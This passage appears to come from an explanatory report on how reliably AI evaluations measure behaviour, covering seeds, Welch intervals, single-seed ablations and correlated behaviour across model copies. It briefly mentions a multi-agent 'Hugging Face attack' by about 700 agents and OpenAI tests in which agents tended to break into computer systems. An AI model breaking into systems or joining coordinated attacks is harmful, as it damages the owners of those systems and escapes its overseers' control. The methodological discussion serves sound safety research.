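The scores are percentages of correct answers, with standard deviations between seeds, and the intervals use Welch's method. Three seeds are just enough to separate the versions on two of the tests because the runs differed so little. If the runs had varied as much as those in Physical Deception, differences of this size would have been undetectable. The intervals leave out the uncertainty from using only 100 to 150 questions per test.

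Liu and colleagues removed parts of the new reward to see which ones mattered, but they ran each variation with only one random seed. They acknowledge that the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also tested larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, without further training. Those results show how well the planning method works with existing models, but not how training with the new reward would change them.

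All three seeds also started from the same pretrained model, so they don't show how much results vary with pretraining. For the largest models, developers may run even the later stages only once because of the cost. If such a model shows a behaviour, that single run is compatible with as few as 5% of similar runs producing it.

Running many copies of a model doesn't add training runs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies, which is likely when they share a network and read the same messages. About 95% of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they represent only two trained models, both from the same developer.

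Extra episodes can still help someone decide whether to use one of those models, provided the episodes are run with the instructions and tools planned for real use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into computer systems during these tests could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it gives customers. Both changed together, so the result doesn't show which caused the drop.
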